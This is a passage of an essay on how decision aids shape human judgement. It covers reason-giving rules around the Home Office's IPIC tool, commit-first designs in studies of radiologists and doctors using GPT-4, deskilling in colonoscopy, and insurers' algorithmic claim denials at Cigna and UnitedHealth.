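If Albright is right, the recommendation made judges less accountable, and poor defendants benefited. Before that, a judge could expect blame for a bad release but hardly any for jailing someone who would have come back to court, because nobody finds out about that mistake. Fear of being wrong therefore pushed judges toward jailing defendants. Reducing that fear corrected a bias, which counts against the view that a heavier burden always leads to better decisions.

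Whether judges should override a score less often depends on what information they have that the formula lacks. Economists who compared judges' overrides with an algorithm's predictions in one bail system found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, seemingly because they used relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic recent events. Requiring written reasons would be most valuable if it discouraged overrides by the first group without hindering the second. A judge can easily write "He has a new job and his employer is in the courtroom" if it is true, but a judge reacting to last week's headlines can write "danger to the public" just as easily.

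### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases immigration officials should look at next. It applies written rules to people's records, ranks the cases, and suggests an action for each. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

In October 2024 the campaign group Privacy International reported that Home Office officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. It argued that this requirement pushes officials towards accepting. The group based its report on training materials that the Home Office had disclosed, and said they mentioned recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme (which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay).

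The Home Office gave its account of IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on requests for official documents, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (11 November 2024) quotes it at length. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones, and that there are no targets for how many they accept. It said that clicking "accept" has no effect on a migrant until someone enters the action in the main casework system. It also said that the tool was not trained on data and that staff check a random sample of its output each year.

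The department denied that IPIC recommends whether to grant an application or refuse bail, and said it only suggests which case to take up. When asked about a specific list of decisions, it said IPIC was not used for them, but it later told the ICO that the list did not cover all of its casework. The department and Privacy International seem to contradict each other, but they may be describing the same thing. A program can plausibly put a man's file at the top of the pile for removal, which is already serious for him, without ordering his removal.

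None of these replies addresses the asymmetry. A department can encourage its staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejecting one more work than accepting it. The evidence for the asymmetry is one campaign group's reading of the training materials, but the claim is specific about what officials have to fill in, and the replies in the notice don't deny it. The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its user guides. The Commissioner let it withhold the rest, accepting that people could use the criteria to keep their own cases off the list. The ruling did not address how carefully officials review recommendations.

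On 18 August 2025 Privacy International took the dispute further by complaining to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic monitoring of migrants. According to its account, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the complaint alleges limited human involvement, unclear guidance, and "design nudges" that lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also argues that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which would trigger stricter legal rules. Computer Weekly reported that the submission ran to 94 pages and that the regulator could forbid the unlawful use of such tools. Privacy International's account records no ruling. On 27 October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, listed IPIC among the systems that the Home Office is trying out or using,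 and called it opaque.

### Sixty cases and ten minutes

In a hypothetical example, an official has sixty cases to decide in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each. The tool is right in 54 cases and wrong in six. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it takes a ten-minute explanation, which is longer than the time she has for the case.

If she rejects all six wrong recommendations, she spends an hour writing reasons. She then has seven minutes for each case instead of eight, or she goes home an hour late, or she clears 52 cases while a colleague clears 60. Over a week that gap grows to nearly 40 cases, which she will notice even if nobody sets a target for acceptances.

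She will also be unsure about most of the six. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong, she can spend ten minutes defending her doubt to a manager or accept the recommendation with a click. If she rejects only the two most glaring mistakes, she will have accepted 58 of the sixty recommendations, and the department could conclude that its tool is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The rule will have reduced the number of corrections and hidden the need for them. A yearly check of a random sample could reveal the problem if the reviewers read the underlying files instead of relying on the acceptance rate.

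Changing who has to write changes the incentive, at a price:

| Rule | Minutes of writing if she accepts all sixty | Minutes of writing if she rejects the six wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes for each rejection | 0 | 60 |
| Ten minutes for each acceptance | 600 | 540 |
| One minute for every decision | 60 | 60 |

Requiring full reasons only when an official accepts the tool's recommendation is unworkable, because she doesn't have enough hours in the day to write them. A one-minute note on each of her sixty cases takes an hour, the same as six long explanations, but she spends that hour whatever she decides, so agreeing with the tool no longer saves her time. The drawback is that one minute is enough to write a stock phrase, and after a few weeks she will have several to reuse.

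There is a reasonable argument for requiring reasons only from people who override the tool. If the tool decides better than most of its users, and many of their overrides are careless or prejudiced, making overrides slightly harder should improve the average decision. The written reasons would also leave a record of circumstances the tool misses. Cummings describes the rules inside decision aids as brittle because no model can allow for every relevant circumstance.

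Kentucky's rule, like the one reported for IPIC, required a reason only from officials who disagreed with the recommendation. In Kentucky, the option that needed no explanation was releasing the defendant. With IPIC, as Privacy International describes it, that option may be the next step towards deporting someone. An official who avoided writing an explanation because they were tired or in a hurry would therefore help a Kentucky defendant but could seriously harm a migrant.

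This suggests requiring reasons from anyone who detains, deports or refuses, whether or not the tool agreed. A judge could then no longer jail a high-risk defendant just by pointing to the score. Kentucky's default allowed this because it covered only low and moderate scores. In the hospital, the doctor would have to explain withdrawing the father's treatment even if the program had recommended it. But the rule always makes the lenient option easier. For the father, that may mean more weeks on a ventilator that he would have hated, so a hospital might do better to require reasons whichever choice the doctor makes. Hospitals make far fewer such decisions than immigration offices do, so they have more time for each one.

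### Who should read the reasons?

Requiring written reasons can make the decider think and give someone else something to check. A design may do one of these well and the other badly.

An official will probably think most carefully if she has to write her reasons before seeing the tool's recommendation. She can't copy the tool's answer or justify a choice she has already made, but she has to work through every file, including the easy ones. Commit-first design is similar, but she also records her decision before the advice appears.

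Reasons addressed to a manager are easy to collect, but officials know who will read them. If the manager's department built the tool, an official can guess which explanations the manager will like, much as the advertising staff could. Hiding the tool's recommendation from the reviewer would help, because she would have to judge the reasons without knowing whether they agreed with the tool, and "as recommended" would not count as an explanation.

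Written reasons are better for catching errors when they are addressed to the person affected rather than to a manager. Suppose an official accepts a recommendation to begin a removal and has to write to the man concerned, "You have no outstanding appeal." He may know that his solicitor lodged one on Tuesday. A manager would miss the mistake because the manager sees the same out-of-date record as the official. Similarly, if a doctor has to write to a patient's family, the patient's sister may remember something about the nursing home that nobody told the doctor.

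This design does less to improve the official's thinking. She usually writes the letter after deciding, and she knows that its reader wants a different decision. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that a letter written under these conditions is likely to be defensive. She may also write less candidly if she thinks a court will see it. But even a defensive letter has to state facts, and the man can contest any that are false.

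The Home Office's worry that people will game the system is a fair objection to publishing IPIC's criteria, but a weaker one to individual letters, because an official can tell a man why she is acting on his case without explaining how the tool ranked him against thousands of others. A more awkward problem is that the ranking itself may be the reason. If she opened his file only because it was at the top of her list, a letter about his expired visa would be true but wouldn't explain why officials chose him over others with expired visas.

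### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People can leave out the true reason without meaning to. In one scenario that Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots, a display message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. Pilots shut the engine down, and when they later explained why, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never been there. Their explanations were sensible, since nobody should shut down an engine because of a single message, but they had sincerely misremembered seeing the evidence a careful pilot would want.

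Anyone who read those explanations would have thought the pilots had checked the alert properly. An official who accepts a recommendation and then writes three lines about the case may give the same false impression. Her facts may even be correct, because she can find them in the file after deciding.

Research that didn't involve machines supports the same conclusion. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

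Reasons can also hide prejudice. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman applying to be police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. People rated whichever quality the man had as more important for the job, and the more they did this, the more objective they thought they had been. The effect disappeared when people had to decide which qualities mattered before they learned which applicant was which. If a rule had required reasons only afterwards, people would have cited qualifications, and their bias would have stayed hidden.

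Professionals may also knowingly choose which reasons to state. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial decisions in American criminal courts, describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy while dealing with bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. A judge who cites a score may have relied on it or may have already decided and found it useful to quote, and one who never mentions it may still have been swayed by it. No judge is likely to write on a form that they released someone because they would not get the blame, which is the motive in Albright's finding about cover.

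An immigration office could measure the influence of a tool's recommendations by comparing cases with and without them, rather than by reading officials' reasons more closely. It could hide the recommendation on a randomly chosen tenth of its files. If officials took action in 70% of those and 90% of the rest, the recommendation would account for most of the 20-point difference, however seldom their notes mentioned it. The comparison would not show whether the extra actions were mistakes or which of them the tool had caused. A man whose file was in the larger group would still get a letter about his expired visa, and he could not tell from it whether the tool had changed the outcome.

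## Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice

In a commit-first design, a person records a judgement before the system shows its recommendation, so every file holds some evidence of whether the tool swayed the decision. If an official enters "no action", sees the recommendation and changes her entry to "begin removal", the tool probably changed the outcome. Hiding the recommendation on some files can't show whether the tool swayed the official in a particular case.

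The father's doctor could work this way too. The prognosis program hides its forecast until she enters her own estimate of his chance of being alive in six months, say 20%, along with how sure she is and whether she would propose continuing or stopping treatment. The program then shows its forecast of 8%. She keeps or revises her entries, and a log stores both versions. Psychologists have long used nearly the same sequence to study advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a prediction, rated their confidence in it, read an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decided again. The aircraft-identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, also reminded people of their first answer before they confirmed or revised it.

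Recording a judgement first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. A doctor who sees the program's 8% first might settle on 10% and read the lung scans for signs that the man is dying. If she has already written 20%, she has made her own judgement and can investigate why the two figures differ. Perhaps she overlooked a failing kidney, or perhaps the program used a frailty rating from another patient's chart.

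Her own 20% can also become an anchor. Once she has written it down, she may look for arguments to defend it, as people in the accountability experiments did when they had already committed to a view.

### Other ways of presenting advice

Most aids show their advice immediately. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were fake and wrong far more often than a hospital would presumably tolerate, so the drop in ordinary practice could be much smaller.

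Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulging blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when the AI had raised false alarms on those scans. The very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times.

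An aid can also give its advice only when the user asks for it. This leaves the user in control, but a tired doctor can still ask as soon as she opens the file.

A more radical alternative is to give no recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person picks a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may also help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The father's doctor could ask for the evidence for and against his surviving six months, and the program would list his improving oxygen levels and his frailty without combining them into an overall judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, but acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations.

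Studies of showing people evidence instead of a recommendation have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a hypothesis than when they got a recommendation. They also relied on the system less, and ignored sound help slightly more often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no gain in accuracy. In that study, 290 people solved puzzles by judging whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for those who got a recommendation.

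The two groups made different kinds of errors, however. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while people who got only evidence kept about the same standard as people with no help. Knowing more about the subject helped people tell real themes from false ones, but it did not stop a recommendation from lowering their standard. If this carries over to hospitals, two programs could lead to equally accurate decisions overall, but one could lead doctors to wrongly declare more patients beyond help.

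### What people do after they have committed

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested commit-first design as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision, like the checklists and time-outs that hospitals use before a diagnosis. The 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give an initial answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

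| How people got advice | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| A forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think cut the share who followed the AI's wrong advice about the ingredient from 64% to 48%. People who were forced to think still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy was no better than if they had seen the suggestion at once, so they must have lost about as much on the questions where the AI was right as they gained where it was wrong. Commit-first design did not differ significantly from the other two forcing functions, one of which, a 30-second delay, is cheaper to build.

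Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose an aid by asking its staff which one they preferred could easily choose badly. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from the forcing designs. However, *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some work found forcing functions can make automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can overload people and reduce their performance.

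#### Judging a defendant's guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to research they cite, the officials depart from its estimates only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group confirmed or changed an AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement, while the other gave their own judgement first. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witness statements.

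Of the people who judged first, 66% got that case right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. After the first group saw the assessment, only 43% gave the right final answer. This was not significantly different from the other group, where 34% were right when they confirmed or changed the assessment. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found that judging first improved people's first judgements, but that the advantage disappeared after they saw the wrong advice.

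Only ten of the 74 people who had judged first ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment, while 32 gave the right answer. The scale had only three points, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The AI's conflicting assessment seems to have unsettled them. A similarly unsettled doctor might suggest another week on the ventilator, which would look like caution in the log even though it came from a wrong forecast.

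Agudo and colleagues conclude that someone else should make the final decision when the person and the machine disagree. They also describe a more favourable experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate.

#### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

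Professionals who recorded their own judgement first rarely changed it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment at once, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The eight changed 70 of their 10,560 entries, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI.

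Anchoring was weaker in the commit-first group. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, its members were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice at once. When the AI was right, the commit-first group was right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. Since the AI was usually right, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 90% for the commit-first group, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. These figures look better than they are, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and a radiologist who marked every one absent would have scored 93%.

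Recording a judgement first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. This may be because the form started with every finding marked absent, so a radiologist could commit to most of her answers by leaving them unchanged. A hospital form with "continue treatment" already ticked could likewise record a judgement that the doctor never made.

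The radiologists who committed to a judgement first called the AI's advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people the difference could be chance. When they saw something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. They apparently treated disagreement as the AI's mistake once they had made up their minds.

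People may move further toward an AI's advice when they can revise their answer partway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's. The father's doctor could likewise revise her 20% to 14%, but in the end she still asks the son to choose between continuing and stopping.

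#### Doctors working with a language model

The best recent trial in medicine is reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with theirs. One group consulted it from the start. The other first answered alone, using ordinary medical references, then pasted in their answers for a second opinion.

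Doctors' scores averaged 75% before they saw any AI advice, 82% when they saw it after recording their own judgement, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but doctors who saw the advice first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would affect a patient. They also spent slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688. Among doctors who recorded their judgement first, the advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group.

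When doctors recorded their answers first, those answers unexpectedly influenced the program. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. Yet in a sample of cases where it had the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it went first, its list matched a doctor's that closely only 3% of the time. A doctor who had missed something could therefore have mistaken a repetition of her own opinion for confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this kind of influence by giving language models the same cases with no clinician's reasoning, with an expert's, and with misleading reasoning. Clinicians' reasoning steered the models towards both accurate and harmful advice. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the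 program on the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

### When the aid is better than the person

Suppose a doctor and an aid each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. The aid is right in 90 and the doctor in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 72 cases, only the aid in 18, only the doctor in 8, and neither in 2. She commits first and reconsiders only when they disagree. If she switches to the aid's answer in a share *a* of the 18 cases where it is right, and in a share *b* of the 8 cases where it is wrong, her final score is

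72 + 18*a* + 8(1 − *b*)

If she accepts good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time, she gets 93 cases right, three more than the aid would alone. If she accepts good advice only 60% of the time, she gets 87.6 right, which is better than her unaided 80 but worse than the 90 she would get by copying the aid's answer every time.

If she can't tell good advice from bad, she will switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, and the formula becomes 80 + 10*a*. Her highest possible score is then 90, which she gets by always switching. To beat the aid, she has to accept its advice sufficiently more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Even if she never gave up her own right answers, she would have to accept good advice more than 56% of the time to beat it.

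This gets harder as aids improve. If an aid is right in 98 cases out of a hundred, the doctor is right and the aid wrong in only 1.6, so she has few chances to improve on its advice and many to make the result worse.

| When they disagree, the doctor accepts | Score with an aid right in 90 cases | Score with an aid right in 98 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80 | 80 |
| 34% of good advice, 20% of bad | 84.5 | 86.3 |
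| 60% of good advice, 40% of bad | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| 90% of good advice, 40% of bad | 93 | 97 |
| All advice | 90 | 98 |

The doctor who beat the weaker aid by three cases does one case worse than the stronger one, though she judges advice just as well as before. To beat the stronger aid, she would have to accept more than 92% of its good advice, even if she rejected all of its bad advice.

The second row of the table shows how people actually behave. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were slightly better than random at telling good advice from bad, and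 much too reluctant to change their minds.

#### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared judgement stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. Across the ten datasets, this was on average about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In the example with the weaker aid, a second doctor who was also right 80% of the time would settle the 26 disagreements and bring the number of correct judgements to 92.8.

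That figure assumes that the two doctors' mistakes are unrelated, which they seldom are. In the real data, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because people often made mistakes on the same cases as the AI. With those rates, the total in the example drops to 88.5, below the total for the aid alone. The arrangement also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Breast-screening programmes have had a similar need for extra review. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which an AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The radiologists found as many cancers with half as many independent readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

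Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had already given alone, without knowing that anyone would use them to settle a dispute. A doctor who knew that her answer would decide whether a man's life support continued might examine his case more carefully, or lean towards the option that looked safer. Involving two doctors also invites diffusion of responsibility, unless the hospital says which of them made the decision.

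#### What the wider research has found

Wider research shows the same pattern as the worked example. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Adding the AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better.

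Those experiments mostly involved older systems. The same researchers have since built an automated review that AI agents update as new papers appear. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Medical trials fit the pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform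 GPT-4 alone.

AutoAnalysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it makes sense for the father. The program could estimate his chance of survival, and the doctor and the son could decide what such a life would be worth to him. The doctor may add nothing to a very good program's estimate, but she and the son know about the nursing home and the granddaughter, and the program doesn't. It would make more sense to have her record her judgement about his wishes before she sees what share of her colleagues would withdraw treatment.

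The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital that thinks wrongly ending a life is worse than wrongly prolonging one could follow the program when it recommends treatment, but require the doctor's own recorded judgement when it recommends withdrawal.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who always follows a better program may eventually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI tools for spotting these growths, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before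 and the three months after the tools were introduced.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies done before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 done without it afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reported a fall of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

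The study was observational. Random assignment kept doctors from choosing which patients to examine without AI, but it didn't make the patients before the change comparable with those after it. The fall remained significant after adjusting for age and sex, though patients may have differed in other ways. The study had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Three months is also too short to tell a lost skill from a lapse of attention by people who had become used to the AI's help. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

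Recording a judgement first might protect people's skills, because they keep practising and can immediately compare their answer with the AI's. Berger and colleagues cite some evidence that people learn better when they try to solve a problem before turning to AI. The colonoscopy study did not test this approach, which would be awkward there because the aid works while the doctor is looking, so she would have to inspect each stretch of bowel twice. Switching the aid off for some patients would be simpler, but those patients might go without a useful check.

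Practice also works better when people find out whether they were right, and a doctor who estimates six-month survival rarely does. After a year, the hospital could use the log to show her, for example, that among patients whose treatment continued, only one in ten of those she gave a 20% chance survived six months.

### Did anybody measure the burden?

Researchers testing commit-first designs asked people how the work felt, but mostly about effort. Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists about mental demand and frustration. The commit-first group averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and the other group 3.8, a difference that was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the task equally difficult whether they saw advice at once or went through a forcing function, and more difficult with no AI. That is slightly encouraging because it suggests people can do more of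 the judging without finding the work much harder, at least when choosing low-carbohydrate ingredients. Everett and colleagues asked doctors about enjoyment and confidence, and nearly all reported plenty of both.

None of these three teams asked participants how responsible they felt for their answers, or varied whether participants were answerable for the outcome. Agudo and colleagues, whose participants judged guilt, asked only how much people trusted themselves and the AI.

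Research on doubt comes closer to the burden people feel. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with more than 800 people, AI advice cut the share of answers in which people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points, about equally whether or not anything was at stake. People with advice were also less accurate, by 17 points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when something was. A commit-first form that offers only "continue" and "stop" would prevent people from withholding judgement even before they saw the advice, which is a good reason to include "I don't know yet".

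The experiments with Belgian cadets measured felt responsibility but included no wrong advice. An experimenter could repeat the first one with some wrong recommendations and have half the cadets record a decision before seeing them. If the cadets who committed first felt more responsible and also caught more errors, that would be the first good sign that feeling responsible and catching errors go together. They might instead feel relieved whenever the machine agreed with them and then check less carefully.

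The log is likely to affect answerability more than feelings. The father's sister could ask why the doctor wrote "20%, continue" at ten past nine and "8%, stop" four minutes later. That's a fair question, and the doctor may have a good answer, perhaps that she rechecked the frailty score and found it was right. But a doctor who stuck to 20% and was wrong would face a harder question, because the log would prove she had seen better advice and rejected it. After one such complaint, her colleagues might start entering whatever they expected the program to say. A hospital could prevent that by using the logs only for training and keeping them out of complaints, but then the sister would never see the first entry.

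## Insurance denials and laws that require a human decider

A record of how long a doctor spent on a case can show whether she judged it at all. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal figures from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

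Cigna's PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis") list shows which illnesses the insurer will cover each test or treatment for. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the computer marks the claim for refusal. Company doctors, known as medical directors, then sign the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, calling it medically unnecessary. The medical director who signed the refusal letter had turned down about 60,000 claims in a single month. The test had found a deficiency, but when van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the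 test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

The letter carried a doctor's name and gave the patient a decision to appeal, so a doctor was still answerable, at least on paper. But if the former employees are right, she had done almost none of the judging and can't have felt much discomfort about a patient whose file she had never opened.

The work of reviewing claims had also unintentionally protected patients. Former executives said that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna paid many of the small ones. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse some 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna added the test. Refusing those claims would have cost more than paying them if a nurse and a doctor had read every file.

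Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

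Refusing claims in bulk has a better defence than the ones Cigna gave. If doctors have carefully established that a test is useless for a certain illness, reading each file adds nothing unless the file contains something the codes leave out. The doctors could judge the rule once and answer for it openly. The company should then tell patients that it refused their claim under a rule, but the signature on each letter suggests that someone judged the claim individually.

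### UnitedHealth's forecasts of a patient's recovery

Most PXDX claims were for a few hundred dollars, so few of them involved grave choices. The tool at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, nH Predict, comes closer to being an aid for such choices. Made by the subsidiary naviHealth, it estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). UnitedHealth uses it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older Americans. The father on the ventilator would be a typical candidate if he recovered enough to leave intensive care, since he would probably need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility.

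Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit.

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices, also repeats the suit's best-known allegation, that only about 0.2% of denied patients appealed and about 90% of those won. These figures don't support the "90% error rate" that many people have drawn from them. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 denials might have been mostly right or mostly wrong, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest. Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 are less extreme but still uncomfortable. Patients appealed about 12% of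 denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected 20-day stay, that margin is less than five hours. The goal may have applied to an average across many patients, which would let a care coordinator keep one person longer if she sent another home early. According to Potter, employees who missed the target risked discipline.

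Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, denies that nH Predict decides coverage. Its spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

### Promises that a doctor would decide

Both lawsuits now depend largely on a promise in the insurers' documents. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the Cigna patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the PXDX claims because Cigna showed that they had never received the letter it sends after a PXDX refusal.

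Cigna's plans stated that a medical director would determine medical necessity. The company argued that it had kept this promise because doctors approved the refusals. The judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the judge has not found that Cigna did what they allege.

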